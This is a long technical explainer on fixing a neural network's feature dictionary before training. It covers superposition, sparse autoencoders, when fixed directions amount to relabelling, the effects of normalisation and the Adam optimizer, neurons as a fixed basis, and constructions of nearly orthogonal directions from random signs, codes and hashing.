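# Fixing a neural network's feature dictionary before training

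## Features, dictionaries and what can be fixed in advance

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers. Much of the research into how networks work treats each list as a sum of a few simpler parts, each a direction in space that stands for some property of the input, such as "this text is French". The collection of all those directions is the network's dictionary. Ordinarily, training sets the directions as a by-product of improving the network's predictions, and researchers look for them afterwards. A designer can instead draw the directions at random, or compute them from a hash function or an error-correcting code, and then keep them frozen while the rest of the network trains. It is not obvious whether such a network loses anything, or computes the same things using different directions.

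### Activations and the residual stream

The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. If there are d of them, they form a vector x in d-dimensional space. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running vector for each token from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector alone. Neither block overwrites the stream. In a simplified form of the notation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, a vector x passes through a layer in two steps:

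x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The stream's vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added to it. All the blocks read from and write to the same d coordinates, so many blocks share a limited number of dimensions.

### Features and their directions

Much of the present vocabulary comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They build partly on an old finding about word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. They call a representation linear if every feature has such a direction and features present at the same time add up.

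A feature in this sense has two parts. The feature direction is the vector along which the network writes the feature. The feature function determines from the input whether the feature is active and how strongly. This function can be as complicated as the layers before it allow, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to be nonlinear in almost every case. Only the last step, which turns the strengths into a vector, is linear. For example, a network may need several layers to recognise French, but it can then record "French, strength 3" by multiplying the French direction by 3.

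What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify. The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow, since a network may detect a property of proteins that nobody yet understands. They prefer the third, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. For most purposes it is enough to call a feature a property of the input that the network represents.

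With m features in all, the working formula is

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature i, and aᵢ is its strength on this input. Nearly all the aᵢ are zero. For a French legal text, x might be roughly 3 times the "French" direction plus 1.5 times the "legal" direction, plus a handful of others out of many thousands. The directions form the columns of the dictionary matrix D, which has d rows and m columns, so the formula shortens to x ≈ Da.

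### Superposition

If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can all stand at right angles, and an inner product with dⱼ recovers the strength of feature j exactly. Superposition is the case where m exceeds d. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can use these at a price, which shows up when a later layer tries to read feature j:

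dⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(dᵢ · dⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The sum on the right is interference, a false signal from the other features. Each term vanishes when its feature is inactive, so interference stays small as long as few features are active together and no two directions overlap much. (The largest overlap between any two directions is the dictionary's coherence.)

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network learned to represent only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

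Researchers dispute how much of this happens in large networks. The idea became popular partly because it explained polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated things, but that explanation was challenged in late 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary design problems caused the best-known cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the neurons are already fairly tidy units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

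These results are about neurons inside the MLP blocks, though, not the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects this type of compression in the stream, where the need for it is greater. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence of interference there, though only in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional stream. In that model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" pushes the model to continue with "utions", although that continuation never occurs in the training text. Crowding in the stream would produce such a connection even though nothing in the data would. The case for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions (overcomplete dictionaries) therefore looks better for the residual stream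 than for neurons.

### Learning a dictionary after training

Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which developed directly from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). They run a large amount of text through a trained network, collect the activations at one place in it, and train a second, much smaller network to reconstruct them.

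The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every candidate feature, aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder turns the strengths back into a dense vector, x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ, where the directions dᵢ and the constant vector b are learned too. So the encoder holds the SAE's guess at the feature functions, and the decoder holds the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

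‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, the other penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, include the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the activity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

This encoder, one matrix and a ReLU, is deliberately weak. Finding exactly the sparsest set of strengths that explains x is computationally intractable, but there are better approximations than this one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot read. A single simple layer is about as powerful as the network's own layers, so it is less likely to do this.

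SAEs find recognisable features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a feature that responds only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

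The features an SAE learns also depend on the training run. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the columns is arbitrary and warns against reading an SAE as the one true set of features, but runs differ in much more than order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and found that just 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B were common to different runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the older and smaller GPT-2 and got a milder result: the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two experiments used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Gerasimov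 and colleagues also found that the features that failed to recur lay in much the same region of space each time, so the runs seem to have divided the same region into different features.

### Why fix the directions

This kind of result makes it hard to tell which dictionary, if any, the network uses. Bricken and colleagues themselves asked whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards.

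A fixed dictionary removes some of this uncertainty. The designer knows every direction before training begins, and direction 12, for example, stays the same vector throughout training and across runs. The dictionary also needs little storage, because a short formula can regenerate a direction from its index. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a transformer on this principle in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. They calculate that the largest learned dictionaries they considered would have increased the size of a model from 1.3 billion parameters to 14.2 billion.

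The remaining appeal of fixing the dictionary is certainty about which dictionary the network uses, but this also requires a sparse bottleneck, a layer that lets through only a combination of a few dictionary directions. Nothing outside the dictionary can then influence the computation that follows. A learned dictionary inside the same bottleneck would give the same assurance. Whether the dictionary is fixed or learned, researchers would still have to work out what each direction means.

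### Four things a designer can fix

"Fixing the dictionary" is a loose phrase, because a designer can fix at least four things, largely independently of one another.

The features' directions are the obvious thing to fix in advance. A designer can give each of 10,000 features a vector of random plus and minus signs, scale it to length one, and never update it. Training still determines what each feature detects.

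Fixing the feature function is much more drastic. Suppose feature 12 is active whenever the input has a positive inner product with a certain random vector, and that vector never changes. Training can then change only what later weights do with feature 12. If none of the random vectors picks out French, the network has to detect French by combining features that detect other things.

A designer can also fix the human meaning of a direction. For example, they could reserve one direction for "this text is French" and penalise the network in training whenever the strength along it disagrees with a human label. The vector itself could be random or learned.

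Finally, the number of features active at once can be fixed in advance. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues keep the 64 largest of 16,384 feature strengths and set the rest to zero, while training determines the directions and the rules for firing.

Fixing one of these does not guarantee the others, and even extreme sparsity does not ensure that each neuron has a single clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain this with an example of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it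 fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favors the neuron that fires for two features.

### Relabelling or constraint

A network may lose nothing when its directions are fixed, because the choice of directions may be only a choice of labels. Elhage and colleagues describe a basic case in which applying an invertible linear map M to all the word embeddings, and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them, changes every direction but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. If fixing a dictionary works the same way, the weights before it learn to write along the given directions and the weights after it learn to read from them. This argument requires that the surrounding weights are free to adjust and that the architecture treats all directions alike. The second requirement fails where an activation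 function acts on each coordinate separately.

The other answer is that fixing the dictionary constrains the network. In the worst case, some functions can't be computed with any setting of the remaining weights. In milder cases, the network can still compute them, but they require more resources, such as extra width, or take longer to learn. We have some reason to suspect a constraint under superposition, because the overlaps dᵢ · dⱼ determine which features interfere with each other, and a fixed dictionary sets those overlaps before the network is trained on any data.

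Loss at equal compute is the most direct evidence. If networks with fixed and learned directions reach the same loss with the same compute, that favours relabelling, while a lasting gap favours constraint. For this test, the networks must differ only in whether their directions are fixed or learned. Mack and colleagues estimate that their network takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability, but theirs also has a sparse bottleneck in every layer, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the directions. The proper control would be a network with the same bottleneck and a learned dictionary.

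A gap in loss also doesn't show whether the constraint makes some functions unreachable or only harder to learn. If the gap closes with longer training, the functions were reachable but slow to learn. If it remains, either no weights can produce the functions, or such weights exist and training failed to find them. Distinguishing these cases requires a proof that no such weights exist or an explicit construction of them.

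The features found are the hardest evidence to interpret. If fixing the dictionary only relabels the features, the same properties should turn up under new directions. The studies of SAE stability mostly match features by the angle between their directions, which is useless here because the fixed directions differ from the learned ones by design. A fair test has to compare when features fire. It also has to allow for disagreement among learned dictionaries. Two SAEs on the same network can share as little as 30% of their features, so a 30% overlap between a fixed dictionary and a learned one would not show that fixing the dictionary constrained which features were found. Two dictionaries can also perform almost equally well with mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data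 with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one representative setup only 2% of the features strictly matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

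## When fixing directions changes nothing but the labels

Consider two layers with nothing between them. The first computes h = W₁x and the second computes y = W₂h. To keep things simple, let each entry of x be the strength of one feature, so that column i of W₁ is the direction of feature i in the hidden vector h. Now pick any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, reverses exactly. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output becomes

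y = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁x = W₂W₁x

Every feature direction dᵢ has moved to Adᵢ, but the output is the same for every input. So if a designer freezes the directions at Adᵢ, the network can still compute what it would have computed with dᵢ, as long as training can set the weights that read them.

Take two features, "French" and "legal", and suppose training would have placed them at d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). On a French legal text with strengths 3 and 1.5, the hidden vector is

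h = 3(1, 0) + 1.5(0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 1.2)

Suppose the next layer needs twice the French strength minus the legal strength, which is 4.5 here. Reading weights of (2, −2.75) give that value, since 2 × 3.9 − 2.75 × 1.2 = 4.5.

A designer instead fixes the directions at f₁ = (0, 1) and f₂ = (1, 0). The A of the argument is then the matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75), which carries d₁ to f₁ and d₂ to f₂. The hidden vector becomes (1.5, 3), and multiplying the old reading weights by A⁻¹ gives (−1, 2). The answer is again −1.5 + 6 = 4.5, and the two networks give the same answer for every other pair of strengths too. In practice nobody has to calculate A, because training only has to arrive at (−1, 2) instead of (2, −2.75).

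The network gained nothing from replacing its learned directions, which overlapped by 0.6, with the designer's perpendicular ones. Overlap causes interference when a layer reads a feature by taking the inner product with that feature's own direction, which in the first network would give 3.9 for French instead of 3. But a layer can learn any reading vector, including (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the "legal" direction and gives exactly 3.

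A clean reading vector exists for every feature if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only when there are no more features than dimensions (m ≤ d). A matrix A can then turn any such dictionary D into any other such dictionary F. To construct A, we can extend each dictionary with d − m more directions to form invertible square matrices D* and F*, and set A = F*(D*)⁻¹.

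The equivalence is mathematically exact, but a poor choice of directions can still make a network hard to train. If the two fixed directions were nearly parallel, such as (1, 0) and (0.99995, 0.01), the reading vector for the second feature would be (0, 100), which would multiply any noise in the second coordinate by 100.

### What survives when features outnumber dimensions

If "French" is at (1, 0) in a plane and "legal" is at (0, 1), then a third feature, "medical", placed at (0.6, 0.8) has a direction equal to 0.6 times the French direction plus 0.8 times the legal one. A text with French at 0.6 and legal at 0.8 produces the same hidden vector as a text with medical at 1, so no later layer can distinguish the two texts.

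If d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, no invertible matrix A can remove the dependence, because Ad₃ = 0.6Ad₁ + 0.8Ad₂. The three directions, weighted by the strengths (0.6, 0.8, −1), add up to the zero vector both before and after the change. The strength vectors n for which Dn = 0 form the null space of the dictionary D. Since A sends only the zero vector to zero, AD has the same null space. Conversely, two dictionaries that span the whole space and have the same null space always differ by an invertible matrix A. This is because the rows of each are weighted sums of the rows of the other, and the weights that turn the first dictionary's rows into the second's are the entries of A.

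Three directions spaced 120° apart, by contrast, sum to zero, so the null space of their dictionary consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). A network with this dictionary can distinguish the two texts above, but it can't distinguish a text where all three features are equally strong from one where all three are absent. The two dictionaries make different inputs indistinguishable, so neither is a relabelling of the other.

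The share of a dictionary that A can absorb shrinks quickly as features are added. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the dictionary contains 10 million numbers and A contains 1 million. The other 9 million describe the null space, and freezing the dictionary freezes them. (Training can also rescale each feature separately, but this accounts for fewer than 10,000 numbers.)

Two inputs with different feature strengths produce the same activations only if the difference between their strengths lies in the null space of the matrix of feature directions. If at most k features are active on any input, that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. For directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, any d of them are linearly independent with probability one, so every nonzero vector in the null space has more than d nonzero entries. In principle, then, inputs with different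 feature strengths always produce different activations if at most d/2 features are active on each.

This guarantee means only that the strengths can be recovered, perhaps by a long search. The next layer of a network usually has just a single matrix and a simple nonlinearity to recover them with, so interference matters, and interference depends on the angles between directions.

The Gram matrix DᵀD records those angles. A general A changes it, as in the first example, where the overlap fell from 0.6 to 0. A rotation does not. If R is a rotation, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

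(RD)ᵀ(RD) = DᵀRᵀRD = DᵀD

Conversely, two dictionaries with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The surrounding architecture therefore determines what the designer has fixed. If a trainable d × d matrix follows the dictionary, the network can still learn the angles, and only the null space stays fixed. Without such a matrix, the angles in that layer stay fixed too.

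In either case, training still determines which feature takes which direction. In the dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the three overlaps are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Training could assign the closest pair to two features that never occur together and the perpendicular pair to two that often do. But it can't create a close pair where the dictionary has none, so a network that would have stored information in learned angles can't do so with a fixed dictionary.

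### Why normalisation leaves only rotations

Many components write to and read from a transformer's residual stream, and the same A must be used for all of them. Multiplying the stream by A means multiplying every block's output by A and placing A⁻¹ before every block's input. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect that individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. It calls a set of axes privileged if something in the model or its training singles it out.

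The argument needs one correction, because transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = αx / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The denominator is the length of x divided by √d. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising, and the next weights can undo the rotation as before. A general A changes the length by a factor that depends on the input. In the French and legal example, the hidden vector had length 4.08 under the learned directions and 3.35 under the fixed ones, so after normalisation both features would be about 22% stronger in the network with fixed directions. On a text where only "French" is active, the lengths are equal and nothing changes, so no single set of later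 weights can correct both cases.

So the only exact relabellings left are rotations, reflections and a uniform rescaling that the normalisation cancels. Changing the angles between features in a transformer's residual stream is therefore not an exact relabelling, even when the dictionary has fewer features than dimensions. The effect seems small, however, because the normaliser multiplies every feature on a given token by the same factor, which preserves their relative strengths.

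Practical versions of RMSNorm usually learn a separate scale for each coordinate instead of a single α. These scales don't single out the coordinate axes, because they act immediately before a weight matrix that can absorb them.

LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), which makes that direction special. If a designer assigned a feature to it, LayerNorm would erase the feature at every block. A random vector of plus and minus signs loses on average only 1/d of its squared length in a d-dimensional stream, or under 0.1% when d is 1,280.

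### Adam and the coordinate axes

A transformer can compute the same functions after its feature directions are rotated, but training may still depend on the rotation. Plain gradient descent is unaffected because each step is a multiple of the gradient and rotates with it. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, is affected because it scales the step for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step these cancel except for the sign, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount η. For example, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a first step of length η. If the same problem is rotated by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), both weights move by η, and the step is 41% longer.

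Elhage, Lasenby and Olah began to suspect Adam while investigating Tim Dettmers's report that, in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If directions were arbitrary, each feature would spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 dimensions. But in a 200-million-parameter model of that width, they found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer.

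They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution, which the coordinates should follow if features lie in random directions. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell almost exactly to 3 when they measured the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates.

Replacing LayerNorm with the single-scale RMSNorm left performance unchanged and made the tails, if anything, heavier, so LayerNorm was not responsible for them. The resulting model should have been fully rotation-invariant, so Elhage and colleagues rotated all its weights at random after training. The loss barely moved from about 3.02, and changing the random starting weights affected it much more than the rotation did. This result also counted against the idea that rounding errors had tied the model to its axes.

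Their next experiment comes closest to a direct test of relabelling. They trained one transformer with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every block, and another with a different random rotation at every point where a block reads or writes. Their losses differed slightly from the ordinary model's early on, but matched it to within noise after about a billion tokens. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. With a single shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the blocks used internally, where the weights are stored. With independent rotations, they mostly vanished, so the outliers seem to need many layers that share the same axes.

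Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer because they had ruled out other causes, but they did not firmly blame it. Caples and Neuhaus later reproduced the outliers in a model of 12 million parameters trained on short children's stories. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the residual stream had no privileged axes. This is direct evidence that Adam is the cause, though it comes from a tiny model.

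Two fixed dictionaries related by a rotation therefore allow the same functions but may train differently under Adam. The rotation experiments suggest that the difference in final loss is too small to notice. But a random rotation leaves a transformer free to learn every angle between its features, so these experiments do not test the harder case of a fixed overcomplete dictionary, which removes that freedom.

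Some recent work goes further and treats individual stream coordinates as meaningful units. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, keep only the sign of each coordinate and define a concept as a set of coordinates whose signs agree across related words. In four language models, this method detected nearly all of 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, at every depth. Replacing every magnitude in the final vector with 1 preserved 56–94% of the models' top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs across coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero.

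These results show that signs hold a lot of information, but signs along randomly rotated axes would probably hold nearly as much. Two vectors 60° apart, for example, agree in sign on about two thirds of randomly chosen axes, so counting sign agreements estimates the angle between vectors in any basis. The shuffling test doesn't address this because it breaks the match between the vector and the output weights, whereas a proper rotation would move both together. Nalagatla and colleagues also found that suppressing a concept required flipping at least 200 to 500 coordinates at once, as one would expect if directions are spread over many axes.

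### Neurons as a dictionary fixed by the architecture

Inside an MLP block, however, a rotation can change the result, because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back returns (1, −1). The only invertible changes that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

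The neuron axes are therefore a fixed dictionary in almost every trained network. The architecture sets one direction per neuron, all at right angles to each other, before training begins. Training determines what makes each neuron fire and what effect its firing has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one vector to the residual stream. This vector is the same for every input but is learned in training, so each neuron has a fixed direction in the hidden layer and a learned one in the residual stream.

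Fixing the hidden axes does not restrict what the network can compute. Suppose a designer wanted the neurons to lie along the columns of some other invertible matrix Q. The layer would convert its input to those coordinates, apply ReLU and convert back, and the whole block would compute

W₂Q ReLU(Q⁻¹W₁x)

An MLP that applies its nonlinearity along the axes given by an invertible matrix Q is an ordinary MLP with weights Q⁻¹W₁ and W₂Q. Any such choice of axes therefore gives the same set of functions. The number of neurons and the shape of the activation function limit which functions the network can represent.

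Once the axes are in place, though, training has a reason to use them, since a neuron is the only thing in the layer that can switch on and off by itself. Whether features actually line up with neurons is an empirical question. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata now estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since modern neurons can respond in both directions.)

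The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes this as branching into neighbouring territory and counts it as orderly, but someone who required a single fixed pattern per neuron would count it as a mixture.

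The most relevant evidence for fixed dictionaries comes from the older image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now attributes that neuron's behaviour to a V shape common to both. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The neuron axes were just as fixed as before, so fixing them can't have made the original mixtures unavoidable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts. If this holds generally,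 a fixed dictionary with too few directions makes a network's features less detailed more than it makes them harder to interpret.

*Media Monitor* also reports the views of two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be fair, since researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

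Tigges and colleagues ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which a judge model used to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Token-by-token predictions of the neuron's activation strength undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Both tests favour strong activations, where the descriptions are most precise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that such results depend on the texts used, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. That seems right for safety work, where the unusual inputs are the ones that matter.

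The sparsity result from the same model, in which the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations nearly preserved the loss, has also drawn a direct reply. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

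| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They didn't change one expert that every token passes through. Counting that expert too, inneratom-ai found the model needed 12% of its active neurons. This is still sparse, and neurons at right angles don't interfere with one another in the hidden layer, however many are active. But the growing count makes it harder to explain a prediction in full.

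In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which units cause a language model to make its verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit of only about 100 neurons was enough to control this behaviour. They also found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. In this comparison, a dictionary that the architecture fixed in advance did as well as one that researchers had trained for the purpose.

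Shone and Dunlap made the same comparison using neurons' outputs. They first switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model's depth. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the answer towards "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in prompts asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by the texts that activate it, but it contributes the same thing to the answer in both settings. They then used such neurons, without further training, to steer models and to detect harmful text. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples.

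## Building many nearly orthogonal directions from random numbers, hashes and codes

If a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Designers usually try to minimize the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two directions.

### Random projection

The simplest recipe needs only coin flips. Every feature gets a direction with d entries, each of them +1/√d or −1/√d at random, so every direction has length one. The inner product of two such directions is

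dᵢ · dⱼ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)/d

where s₁ is +1 if the two directions have the same sign at the first coordinate and −1 if they differ, and so on. Each s has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has variance d. The inner product therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation √d/d = 1/√d. In 2,048 dimensions this is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.7°.

That is the typical pair, but coherence depends on the worst one, and the number of pairs grows with the square of m. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of random signs gets from zero. For a single pair, the probability that the overlap exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate δ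 and solving for m gives

m = √δ · e^(dμ²/4)

The number of directions grows exponentially with both d and μ², so a small change in the tolerated coherence μ changes it greatly. With 2,048 dimensions and a 1% failure rate, the formula allows 78 million directions at a coherence of 0.2, about 10,000 at 0.15, and only about 17 at 0.1. That last figure is far below the 2,048 directions of the coordinate axes, which have no overlap at all.

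For m random directions in d dimensions, the formula implies a coherence, or largest overlap between any pair, of roughly √(4 ln m/d). *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives the coherence as √(2 ln m/d), but that is the largest overlap between one given direction and all the others. For 4.2 million random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the coherence is about 0.17, nearly eight times the typical overlap.

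The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma expresses the same phenomenon in terms of distances. Take any N points, in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. A suitable random matrix R with d rows, where d is a constant times ln N/ε², will with high probability satisfy

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Rx − Ry‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

for every pair of points x and y. The original dimension doesn't appear in the requirement. To apply the lemma to a dictionary, think of the m feature strengths as a vector in an m-dimensional space with one axis per feature. The dictionary D projects that space down to d dimensions. The axes start out perpendicular, and because inner products can be calculated from lengths, they end up nearly perpendicular.

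### The smallest possible overlap

There is a limit to what any dictionary can do, whether a designer fixes it or training finds it. The Welch bound gives the limit for m unit-length directions in d dimensions, with m greater than d:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

The proof uses the Gram matrix DᵀD. It has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes m, so the squares of the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, which are the overlaps, add up to at least m²/d − m. Their average square is therefore at least (m²/d − m)/(m(m − 1)), which simplifies to the expression under the root, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than this average.

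When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, the typical overlap of random directions. So a random dictionary is about as good as possible when averaged over all pairs, and a cleverer construction can only improve the worst pairs, by an amount that depends on the number of directions. *Two are better than one* (2011) notes that the Welch bound is tight only for fewer than d² directions. For larger dictionaries, a result of Alon, used by Garg and colleagues, shows that coherence μ requires at least on the order of ln m/(μ² ln(1/μ)) dimensions. Random signs need on the order of ln m/μ², which exceeds this minimum by at most a factor of about ln(1/μ).

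### Signed feature hashing

A practical drawback of random signs is that adding one feature to the activations changes all d coordinates, whereas feature hashing changes only one. A hash function is a fixed rule that scatters its inputs in an apparently random way. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) uses one hash function h to assign each feature j to a coordinate h(j), and a second to assign it a sign s(j) of +1 or −1. Coordinate c of the hashed vector φ(x) is the sum of s(j)xⱼ over all features j that h sends to c. Each feature's direction in the resulting dictionary has a single nonzero entry.

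To see what the sign does, expand the inner product of two hashed vectors:

φ(x) · φ(y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ + Σ s(i)s(j)xᵢyⱼ

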